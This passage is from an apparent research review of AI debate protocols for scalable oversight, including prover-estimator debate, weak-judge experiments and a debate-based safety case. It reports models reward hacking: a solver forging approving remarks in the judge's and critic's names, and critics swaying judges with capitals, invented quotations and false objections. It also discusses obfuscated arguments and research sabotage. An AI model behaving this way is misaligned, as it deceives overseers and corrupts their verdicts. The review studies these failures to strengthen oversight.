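3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a leaf, which the human judge decides.

At each split, Alice's reward depends on whether Bob's probabilities for the parts fit the one he gave for the whole. Suppose he gave a claim 60%, but his probabilities for its parts imply 80%. Alice gains 0.2 if she said that 60% was too low, loses 0.2 if she said it was too high, and gets nothing if she said it was about right. At the leaf, her reward depends instead on how Bob's probability compares with the judge's verdict. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. Alice also gets a small reward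 at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives to her answer being right. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

In the older protocols, Bob chose which subclaim to attack, so he had to know where the flaw was. In the new protocol, Alice chooses, and she is rewarded only if she knows where Bob is wrong. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program that puts all its logic into one huge function. Such a program probably has many bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where they are. Under the new protocol, the reviewer can give the code a low probability of working, and the programmer then has to supply evidence, such as tests.

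### Ten subclaims and one hidden error

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, Bob would have a one-in-ten chance of picking it.

Now he gives the whole claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice gets no starting payment. She picks a subclaim, and to keep things short, assume it is a leaf. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gets

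0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she says 90% is too high, the signs change and the average is still zero. She could gain on average if she knew more than Bob. For example, if she knew the third subclaim was true, she could call 90% too low and gain 0.1 every time. But the protocol assumes Bob knows what she knows, so he would have given that subclaim 100%.

Bob's probabilities for the ten subclaims have to be consistent with his 0% for the whole claim. If he treated the subclaims as independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, and Alice could win 0.35 times the round's stakes by saying that 0% was too low. He therefore has to state that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. In the current protocol, he does this by giving a probability to each of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of true and false subclaims. He gives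 10% to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim and 0% to the rest.

If the subclaims aren't leaves, Alice can pick one and hide its possible error among ten more subclaims. Bob then gives each of those a 1% chance of being false, and Alice's average reward is still zero.

### Stability

A dishonest Bob can misuse this freedom by spreading his doubt across the subclaims. Suppose Alice's claim and all ten subclaims are true. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and, as before, that each subclaim has a 10% chance of being the false one. His numbers are consistent with each other. Alice can pick any subclaim and correctly say that 90% is too low, but Bob's error there is only 10 percentage points, compared with 100 on the original claim. After another split into ten, it may be only 1.

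Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to make stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims change the conclusion only a little. An argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if random errors that make each subclaim's answer wrong with a probability of at most ε make the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for every ε and every pattern of errors. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

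Their example is the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies, or two thirds, support the drug. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. If we pick the 10 at random, each of the 40 studies has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is wrong every time. So ρ × 0.25 must be at least 1, which makes ρ at least 4. No other pattern of errors requires a larger ρ, so ρ is exactly 4.

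The same calculation works for a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims, so that one error overturns it. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is false, each has a 1/q chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is at least q. ρ can't be higher than q, because if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most q × ε.

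| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies support the drug | 10 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 |
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 10 |

Training needs roughly ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds of splitting, before the rewards contain a useful signal. Suppose each claim depends on a vote among 99 subclaims, with two thirds in favour, over three rounds. The whole tree has 99^3 = 970,299 leaves, but ρ is 4, so training needs only about 4^3 = 64 debates.

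There is no gain for a proof that needs every step to be correct. A proof with 1,048,576 steps can be split in half twenty times, and each split is a claim that both halves are correct. With ρ = 2 and d = 20, ρ^d is 1,048,576, the same as the number of steps. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes concluded that the requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs of this kind.

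Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with enough independent evidence for each claim, majority voting can turn an unstable argument into a stable one. For example, if three independent tests each give the right answer 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If the three tests share a flaw that makes them fail together, their majority is right only 90% of the time, and a false claim could look well supported. It is also unclear whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

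### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. Completeness guarantees that an honest Alice can win, and soundness guarantees that a dishonest Alice can't.

Completeness requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. She then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and d = 2 rounds of splitting, that minimum is 1/64.

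Suppose Bob tries to stop Alice by giving her true claim a 0% chance. She loses the starting payment of 1/64. Because ρ is 4, he has to be wrong by at least 25 points about some subclaim to make his numbers fit, and Alice picks that one. In the next round he has to be wrong by at least 6.25 points about some leaf, so he might put a true leaf at 93.75%. Alice says that this is too low, and the judge rules that the leaf is true. The stakes have risen to 1, so she gains 0.0625, or 1/16, which is four times what she lost at the start. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round because Bob can shrink his error by up to that factor each round.

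Soundness limits what Alice can earn by giving wrong answers. For any strategy she uses, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average reward to at most

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a is the share of questions she answers correctly and η (eta) is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. If she answers half of the questions correctly in the example above, she gets at most 1/128 + η, so she does better by being right more often. This part doesn't require stability. An unstable argument may cost an honest Alice her reward, but instability doesn't help a dishonest one.

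Together, the two parts imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly once neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, provided that Bob adapts to Alice. But for the theorem to guarantee 95% correct answers in this example, each of the two assumptions about Alice's arguments can fail on at most one question in 6,400. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge can still be misled on a particular one.

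The proof builds Bob's strategy by starting with equal probabilities and adjusting them whenever a test within Alice's abilities can distinguish them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so no one can run this procedure in practice. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists and isn't much more complex than Alice, but training still has to find him.

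Bob also has to know what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the paper assumes they have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

The 2025 preprint contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects. In the original protocol, Bob gave a separate probability for each subclaim, which could depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true. In the corrected protocol, he gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and a random draw from this distribution determines the rewards. This takes a lot of computation. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues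 therefore assume that each claim has only a few subclaims. The protocol would be impractical for a claim decided by a vote among 99 studies, even though such a vote can be very stable.

### The judge at the last leaf

Human judgment enters this game only at the leaf. Until then, the rules compare Bob's estimates with one another.

In the case where Bob lied about a true claim, he ended up giving a true leaf a probability of 93.75%. Suppose the judge can't make sense of the leaf and says "true" half of the time. If Alice correctly says that Bob's estimate is too low, her average reward is 0.5 − 0.9375 = −0.4375, so she loses even though everything she said was true. If she says that the estimate is about right, her reward is 0.

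To break even by telling the truth, Alice needs a judge who accepts true leaves at least 93.75% of the time. A third round of splitting lets Bob reduce his error to about 1.6 points, which raises that threshold to 98.4%. Alice could also learn to bet on the judge's mistakes by saying Bob's estimate is too high when she knows the leaf is true. Training would then reward her for predicting the judge, which is useful only when the judge is right.

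So completeness fails if people can't decide the leaves. A debate about Mochizuki's proof might end with the question of whether Scholze and Stix were entitled to treat certain objects as identical. The debate would have found the disputed step, which was never the difficulty there, and an outsider still couldn't rule on it. Prover-estimator debate addresses flaws that no one can locate, but it assumes that the judge can confirm the leaves. Mistakes that all judges share would be even harder to correct.

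### Choosing subclaims at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. If the split is too sensitive to errors, meaning ρ is above an agreed limit, Bob can point this out, and she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 studies support the drug, but at most 30 do. At least 10 of her 40 statements must then be false. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about the drug. For more complicated arguments, he may have to pick some statements with higher probability than others, but he can calculate those probabilities from the structure of the argument alone.

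With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he reaches a false leaf in at least one of every 64 debates on average. If he repeats the debate 293 times, he has a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. That takes 293 human judgments, compared with 970,299 for checking every leaf of a tree with 99 subclaims per split.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than ρ^d if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A new protocol therefore can't overcome the problem of long chains of necessary steps unless it exploits something more about the judge or the problem being debated.

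The repeated debates also require a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice has only a 5% chance of surviving 293 debates without a loss. Counting her losses would be fairer than requiring her to win every debate. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. But if the judge is wrong 10% of the time on both true and false leaves, the figures could be 10% and 11.25%, and it would take thousands of debates to tell them apart.

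The second debater may not be necessary if an argument is stable enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They replace the second debater with an interactive proof, in which the judge questions a single untrusted AI. This works for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgments are wrong, because the judge can then check a random sample. If the result survives errors in up to 1% of the judgments, their most efficient version needs on the order of a hundred checks, but it protects only against an AI with limited computing power.

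This agrees with Barnes and Christiano, who wrote in 2020 that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. In a stable argument for a false conclusion, the errors have to be common enough for such a search to find. The hardest obfuscated arguments have one false step in a million, so they are not stable.

### Does this solve the obfuscated arguments problem?

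Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate, but argued in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the work should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Barnes also thought "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. The corrected version has the same title, though the claim in its abstract is only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

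Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. Jacob Pfau asked why, since the new protocol at least ensures that debaters gain nothing by obfuscating, and the only remaining problem is letting honest arguments win. Barnes replied that this had been the problem from the start, since a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report.

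The stability calculation supports Barnes on this point. A proof that a primality test works and a bogus argument that RSA-2048 has no factors are both chains of necessary steps. If either chain has a million steps and is split in half twenty times, the protocol guarantees an honest Alice only 1/2^21 of the final stakes, or about one two-millionth. That is barely more than the zero a dishonest Alice would get. Still, Pfau's point matters for training, because an AI could learn under the older rules that obfuscation wins debates, while under this protocol it would learn that obfuscation earns nothing.

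One of the two remaining hopes Barnes described is that obfuscated arguments will be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, such as arguing the streetcar problem once from energy and once from forces. But a model that learned to translate a language without parallel texts might know what a sentence means and have no such argument to offer.

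The other hope is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. They would know for the proof about primality testing but not for the search for factors of RSA-2048.

### An attempt to train language models in this game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Alice had to defend a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question from QuALITY, a test about passages of several thousand words. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided each leaf by a majority of several checks.

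Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob learned after every iteration and Alice after every fifth, so that Bob could adapt to her, as the theory requires. Bob's training minimized the squared difference between his probabilities and the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. This gave him more help than he gets in the original protocol, where the judge decides only the last leaf.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the errors in his probabilities kept fluctuating widely. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the untrained model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

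A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and her next one was not directly related to the first. A correct ruling on the leaf therefore gave the debaters little information about the original answer. Bob's estimates stayed near 50% at every level, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimization. The theory describes the best strategies, but training did not lead the models to them. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy, which made it harder for Bob to learn, and Bob then made no consistent errors that Alice could exploit. Guan and Hou consider this problem structural, not just a matter of scale.

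The experiment shows that the game's rewards don't automatically teach small models to play it. It is weaker evidence of a structural problem with the game, because models that can't split a claim into relevant parts don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The abstract reports that agents learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with Alice hardly changing. The theory guarantees an honest Alice only a small fraction of the final stakes, so even modest noise in the judge's rulings could obscure the signal.

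The experiment did not test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou neither planted hidden flaws nor measured whether Alice was hiding any. They recommend making sure that the judge's verdicts are reliable, the subclaims are coherent and Bob's probabilities are accurate before trying deep arguments with hidden flaws.

Irving said in the 2025 discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets that probe it. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking the mathematics. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence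 for that would look like.

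## Debates before weak judges: whether recursion raises the ceiling

Both protocols leave the last subclaim to the judge. They depend on an idea from the 2018 debate proposal, that a dispute gets easier to judge as the debaters narrow it. Narrowing the dispute is also the usual remedy for the verifiable-flaw ceiling. If the judge can't confirm a critique, the work's author replies to it, the critic answers the reply, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can decide.

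### Narrowing a dispute about one function

One version of the "/safedir" function leaves a short gap between checking a path and opening the file. The critic has named the two lines of code on either side of the gap, but the judge can't tell whether another program could swap the file in between.

The author replies that both lines use the same path, so a file that passes the check must be the file the function opens. This is wrong, but the judge may well believe it.

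The critic answers that a path is only a location, and the file there can change. It proposes a test. The judge adds a ten-second pause between the two lines, calls the function on "/safedir/report.txt", and, during the pause, replaces that file with a link to "/private/passwords.txt". The function opens the password file.

The author now admits that a swap at the right moment would work, but says the gap is far too short for anyone to hit. The critic writes a small program that keeps swapping the file and the link while calling the function repeatedly. The judge runs it on a spare computer, and within a minute the contents of the password file appear on the screen.

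The exchanges made the judge more likely to confirm the flaw, which a remedy for the ceiling has to do. They did not improve the search by the critic, which had located the flaw before the first reply.

### When replies leave room to hide an error

The author could instead have replied that no program an attacker controls can create links in "/safedir". Suppose 400 programs run on the server, and the author argues separately that each one is harmless. The critic has seen unexplained links in the directory, so it knows the claim is false, but it doesn't know which program made them and has to guess which of the 400 arguments is wrong. Prover-estimator debate wouldn't help much, because a single harmful program overturns the conclusion, which makes the argument unstable.

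A dishonest critic can do the same thing. Suppose the function is safe, but the critic claims that a sequence of 50 events could still lead to a swap. The author may have excellent reasons to doubt this but be unable to say which event is impossible. The defence of a critique is itself an argument with steps, so it can contain an error that is hard to find, just as a long answer can.

Suppose a critic has located a flaw that the judge would confirm 10% of the time without any replies. Each exchange narrows the disputed point, so the judge's chance of deciding it correctly rises to 40%, 70%, 90% and then 99%. But in each exchange the critic also has to identify the false part of the author's reply. If it succeeds with probability r each time, the chance that the judge confirms the flaw after d exchanges is r^d times the judge's chance of deciding the remaining point correctly.

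| Exchanges | r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 57% | 18% |
| 3 | 90% | 66% | 11% |
| 4 | 99% | 65% | 6% |

More exchanges always help a critic who knows exactly what is wrong with each reply. A critic who has to guess between two halves gains from the first exchange, but after four exchanges it does worse than it would have with no replies.

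In the dispute about timing, r was close to 1, because each reply made one claim and the critic knew why it was false. The dispute also ended quickly in a certificate, the program that carries out the attack. A certificate can defeat even a long argument. If the critic finds a way to plant a link through one of the 400 programs, the judge can run that attack and ignore what the author wrote about the other 399.

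The author has no such shortcut, because no single test shows that all 400 programs are harmless. Obfuscation is therefore most dangerous when one side defends a general claim through many necessary steps and the other side has no concrete example.

### Judges that did not run the code

Several experiments in 2026 tested debate with a weak AI model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues summarize two earlier studies, both from 2024. In their summary, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain when the judge could see everything.

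Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the whole problem. One AI model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of further speeches, a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its solution without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics.

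Macro-F1, the metric used to score the judges, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1. On one set of puzzles, a judge who approved every solution would have been right 60.8% of the time but scored only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
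| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

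Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate beats consultancy only when the judge's ability is above a threshold, which varies by subject. Judges below that threshold mostly summarized the critic's claims, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check them. Debate can also add little when the judge is already strong. On code, when the researchers replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3.

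Consultancy is also a weak baseline in mathematics. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution and 0.746 after a full debate. Debate beat consultancy because the solver's unopposed arguments lowered the judge's score.

The last two columns show that the replies never raised the score by more than 0.02, and lowered it by 0.05 with the smallest models on mathematics. This is discouraging for recursion, but the experiment tested it only partially, because the rules did not make the debaters narrow their dispute and the judge still had to rule on the whole solution at the end.

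### Missed flaws and wrong verdicts

In two of the debates, judges treated a correct critique differently. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes, where a node's subtree is the node plus everything below it. With three nodes, the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the submitted program accepted smaller totals. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge traced a new three-node case by hand and saw the program build a tree with the wrong total.

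In the other debate, a program printed 4 for the input 0, but the correct answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge rejected the critique with 99% confidence, wrongly claiming that the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1.

This second failure is an easily removed form of the verifiable-flaw ceiling. The critic had found the exact input, and running the program once would have proved the critic right, but the judges in this experiment traced code by hand instead of running it. Being able to run a program would probably have helped this judge more than another exchange of speeches.

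Elasky and colleagues also report how often critics missed flaws. In every 100 debates on code between the larger Qwen models, about 26 began with a wrong solution. The critic objected to 19 of these and approved the other 7. The judge accepted about 9 wrong solutions. The critic had approved at most 7 of those, so the judge overruled the critic's objection in at least one or two cases. Missed flaws may therefore explain most of the wrong solutions the judge accepted, although some of the 19 objections may have named the wrong error.

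Judges with a good critic could do well simply by agreeing with it. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean the judge sided with a right critic 87.5% of the time and with a wrong one 53.4% of the time. By the formula from the abc dispute, if the critic is equally likely to be right or wrong, the judge's agreement raises the chance that the critic is right from 50% to only 62%. The true value may be higher, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic in many cases.

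None of this is much evidence about obfuscation, because the solutions were short enough for a critic to check in full and the solver was trying to be right. The critic could also agree with the solver, so a commenter objected that the setup was a grading aid and not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that description and said they also want to test a zero-sum version.

### Selecting the most convincing debaters

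To test debaters under pressure to win without having to train them, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, which means generating many solutions and keeping the one the judge rates highest. The more solutions there are, the more strongly this favours whatever impresses the judge.

With a critic, the method keeps the solution that the judge rates highest after seeing the strongest critique of each. Suppose the judge initially gives a polished but wrong solution a 90% chance of being right, and a correct but clumsy one 70%. Without a critic, the method would pick the wrong solution. If the strongest critiques lower these ratings to 30% and 60%, it picks the correct one.

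For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming questions, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy.

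A reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where it made the judge more willing to approve. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference, although with so few questions a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The judge in this experiment was weak in an unusual way, because it had to give its verdict in a single word and could not reason first or run anything. For the Lean proofs, running Lean's checker would have removed the problem.

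The critics had no private space to think either. They often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment believes these false alarms made the judge suspicious, and so less likely to confirm the real flaw.

The experiment was unlikely to produce an obfuscated argument, because even the most convincing of 50 ordinary solutions is one the model would write without training. Those 50 probably don't include a long argument built to hide its own error.

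### Training models to win debates

Reinforcement learning can produce tactics that a model would almost never try at first, because it repeatedly strengthens whatever earns reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task well.

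The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and could not use a calculator or run code. In the baseline, the solver, Alice, earned reward when the judge accepted her answer. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, first wrote a short comment on her solution. The judge then voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

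In the baseline, Alice learned to exploit the judge. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order, and a secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first and answered 128. She then added approving remarks, including "Simple & correct", written as if by the judge and by Bob, who wasn't taking part, and the judge accepted her answer.

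A critic could have exposed this mistake in one sentence by pointing out that if letter 7 is still on the pile after lunch, the secretary may type it before letter 9 arrives. But there was no critic, and the tactic spread. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

With Bob present, Alice did not develop these tricks. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy after the peak, which fell in the baseline but held steady under debate. This matters because on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

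Some of Bob's critiques worked as the theory intends. In one debate, Alice's answer depended on a case that required three equal positive numbers with a product of 1 and a sum of about 3.62. Bob objected that this case can't occur. As in the dispute about the file function, the judge could check the objection, and rejected the answer after working out that the sum would have to be 3.

### When the critic exploits the judge

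Bob also learned tricks. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. He still used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In some runs, the researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did.

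When a critic persuades the judge by writing in capital letters, the judge upholds more false accusations, so each verdict is less informative. The 150-word limit reduced this problem by ruling out long misleading arguments, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that it also prevents Bob from explaining subtle flaws, which the judge would then fail to confirm.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. These results are compatible. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and after months of exaggerated critiques it accepts 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it is still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so the solver still has an incentive to be right.

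For the same reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side whatever the truth is. This defence is reasonable if the aim is a better solver, but less reassuring if people want to rely on the critic's reports, as open-source maintainers have to.

### What replies added during training

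Kenton and colleagues also let Alice answer Bob's critique, but this gave no advantage in early tests with the ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Bob responded by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. When Alice could reply, the judge made fewer mistakes, and Alice's accuracy came close to what it had been with the ordinary judge and no reply.

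This is the best evidence among these experiments that an exchange can make up for a weak judge. The reply mainly protected correct solutions from false accusations, which is only half of what recursion has to do. It did not split a hard dispute into easier ones. In a separate test, the researchers had Alice write her solution as short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

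The rules also made a confirmed flaw less useful, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. After confirming an error, the judge might have to solve the whole problem alone.

Another test came close to measuring the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. When they rewarded Bob for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do so fairly accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Bob may also have recognized that some answers were wrong without being able to find the error, so the test doesn't show whether he failed to find the errors or the judge failed to confirm them.

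In some runs, the researchers instructed Alice to give a wrong answer and hide one subtle mistake in the reasoning. At first she obeyed clumsily, once writing in her solution that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, with or without Bob, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

That is encouraging for problems Alice can solve. But solutions to competition problems are about a page long, so a critic can recheck each line. A test of obfuscation would need arguments too long to recheck, with errors placed where the critic can't narrow the search.

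### A weak model in place of a person

An AI judge makes experiments with thousands of debates affordable, but its mistakes may differ from a person's. Most people would probably notice if a solution contained a fake verdict in their own name, but they might not have the patience to retrace a program by hand, as the better AI judges did. The rate at which a small model wrongly rejects critiques is therefore a poor estimate of the same rate for people.

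The judges were also not much weaker than the models they judged. Flash Lite could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems by itself, so it could often check an answer by solving the problem again. People who oversee AI research beyond their own understanding couldn't do that. The grid puzzles are closer to that situation. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of them alone but scored 0.906 as a judge after debates, probably because it could test a proposed rule against the examples in the puzzle. When a task includes something to check answers against, a judge can evidently confirm many more answers than it could find itself.

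The judge and debaters also usually came from the same model family. They may understand each other unusually well, which would make debate look better than it is. They may also share blind spots, so the critic and the judge both miss certain kinds of error. Elasky and colleagues plan to test pairs from different families.

A single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), far too much for people to judge during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect each generation of AI models to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. If so, these experiments can be taken more literally, because the weak model has the role an AI judge would have in practice. But an auditor has to know when the judge was wrong, and the researchers in these experiments knew because they had an answer key. For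 tasks without one, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring accuracy with a more powerful AI judge that plays no part in the training, and people would then need some way to check that judge.

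## Whether the two failures have one cause

An AI company that wanted to rely on debate would have to show that neither failure was hiding wrong answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what this would take. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent that does AI research inside the company. It works for about twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. One danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

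### What the company would have to show

People can't check the agent's work directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical procedure called M. M lists every possible argument and counterargument, and a human judge (or a model that imitates one) rules on every path through them. With ten ways to continue at each of six turns, M would need a million verdicts, while a debate needs only one because it follows a single path.

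The company has to defend both the claim that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and the claim that M's answers are mostly true.

Obfuscation is the main threat to the claim that debate matches M. M would find the false step in an obfuscated argument because it checks every step, but debaters with limited computing power might not. Buhl and colleagues ask for a mathematical proof that the debate rules prevent this failure.

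The claim that M's answers are true depends on human judgment. If judges get the leaves wrong, M is wrong, and so is a debate that matches M perfectly. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about mistakes that judges make consistently. Nobody can prove mathematically how people will judge, so they ask for experiments. Researchers could run trial debates, compare human verdicts with known answers in subjects like mathematics, and look for known biases in other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, people may have undiscovered biases, and it is unclear how low the error rate has to be.

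Some evidence of this kind exists. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates between university students about long stories that the judge could see only in short excerpts. After several months of practice, judges were right about 84% of the time but confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of questions. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments with simple oversight methods and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

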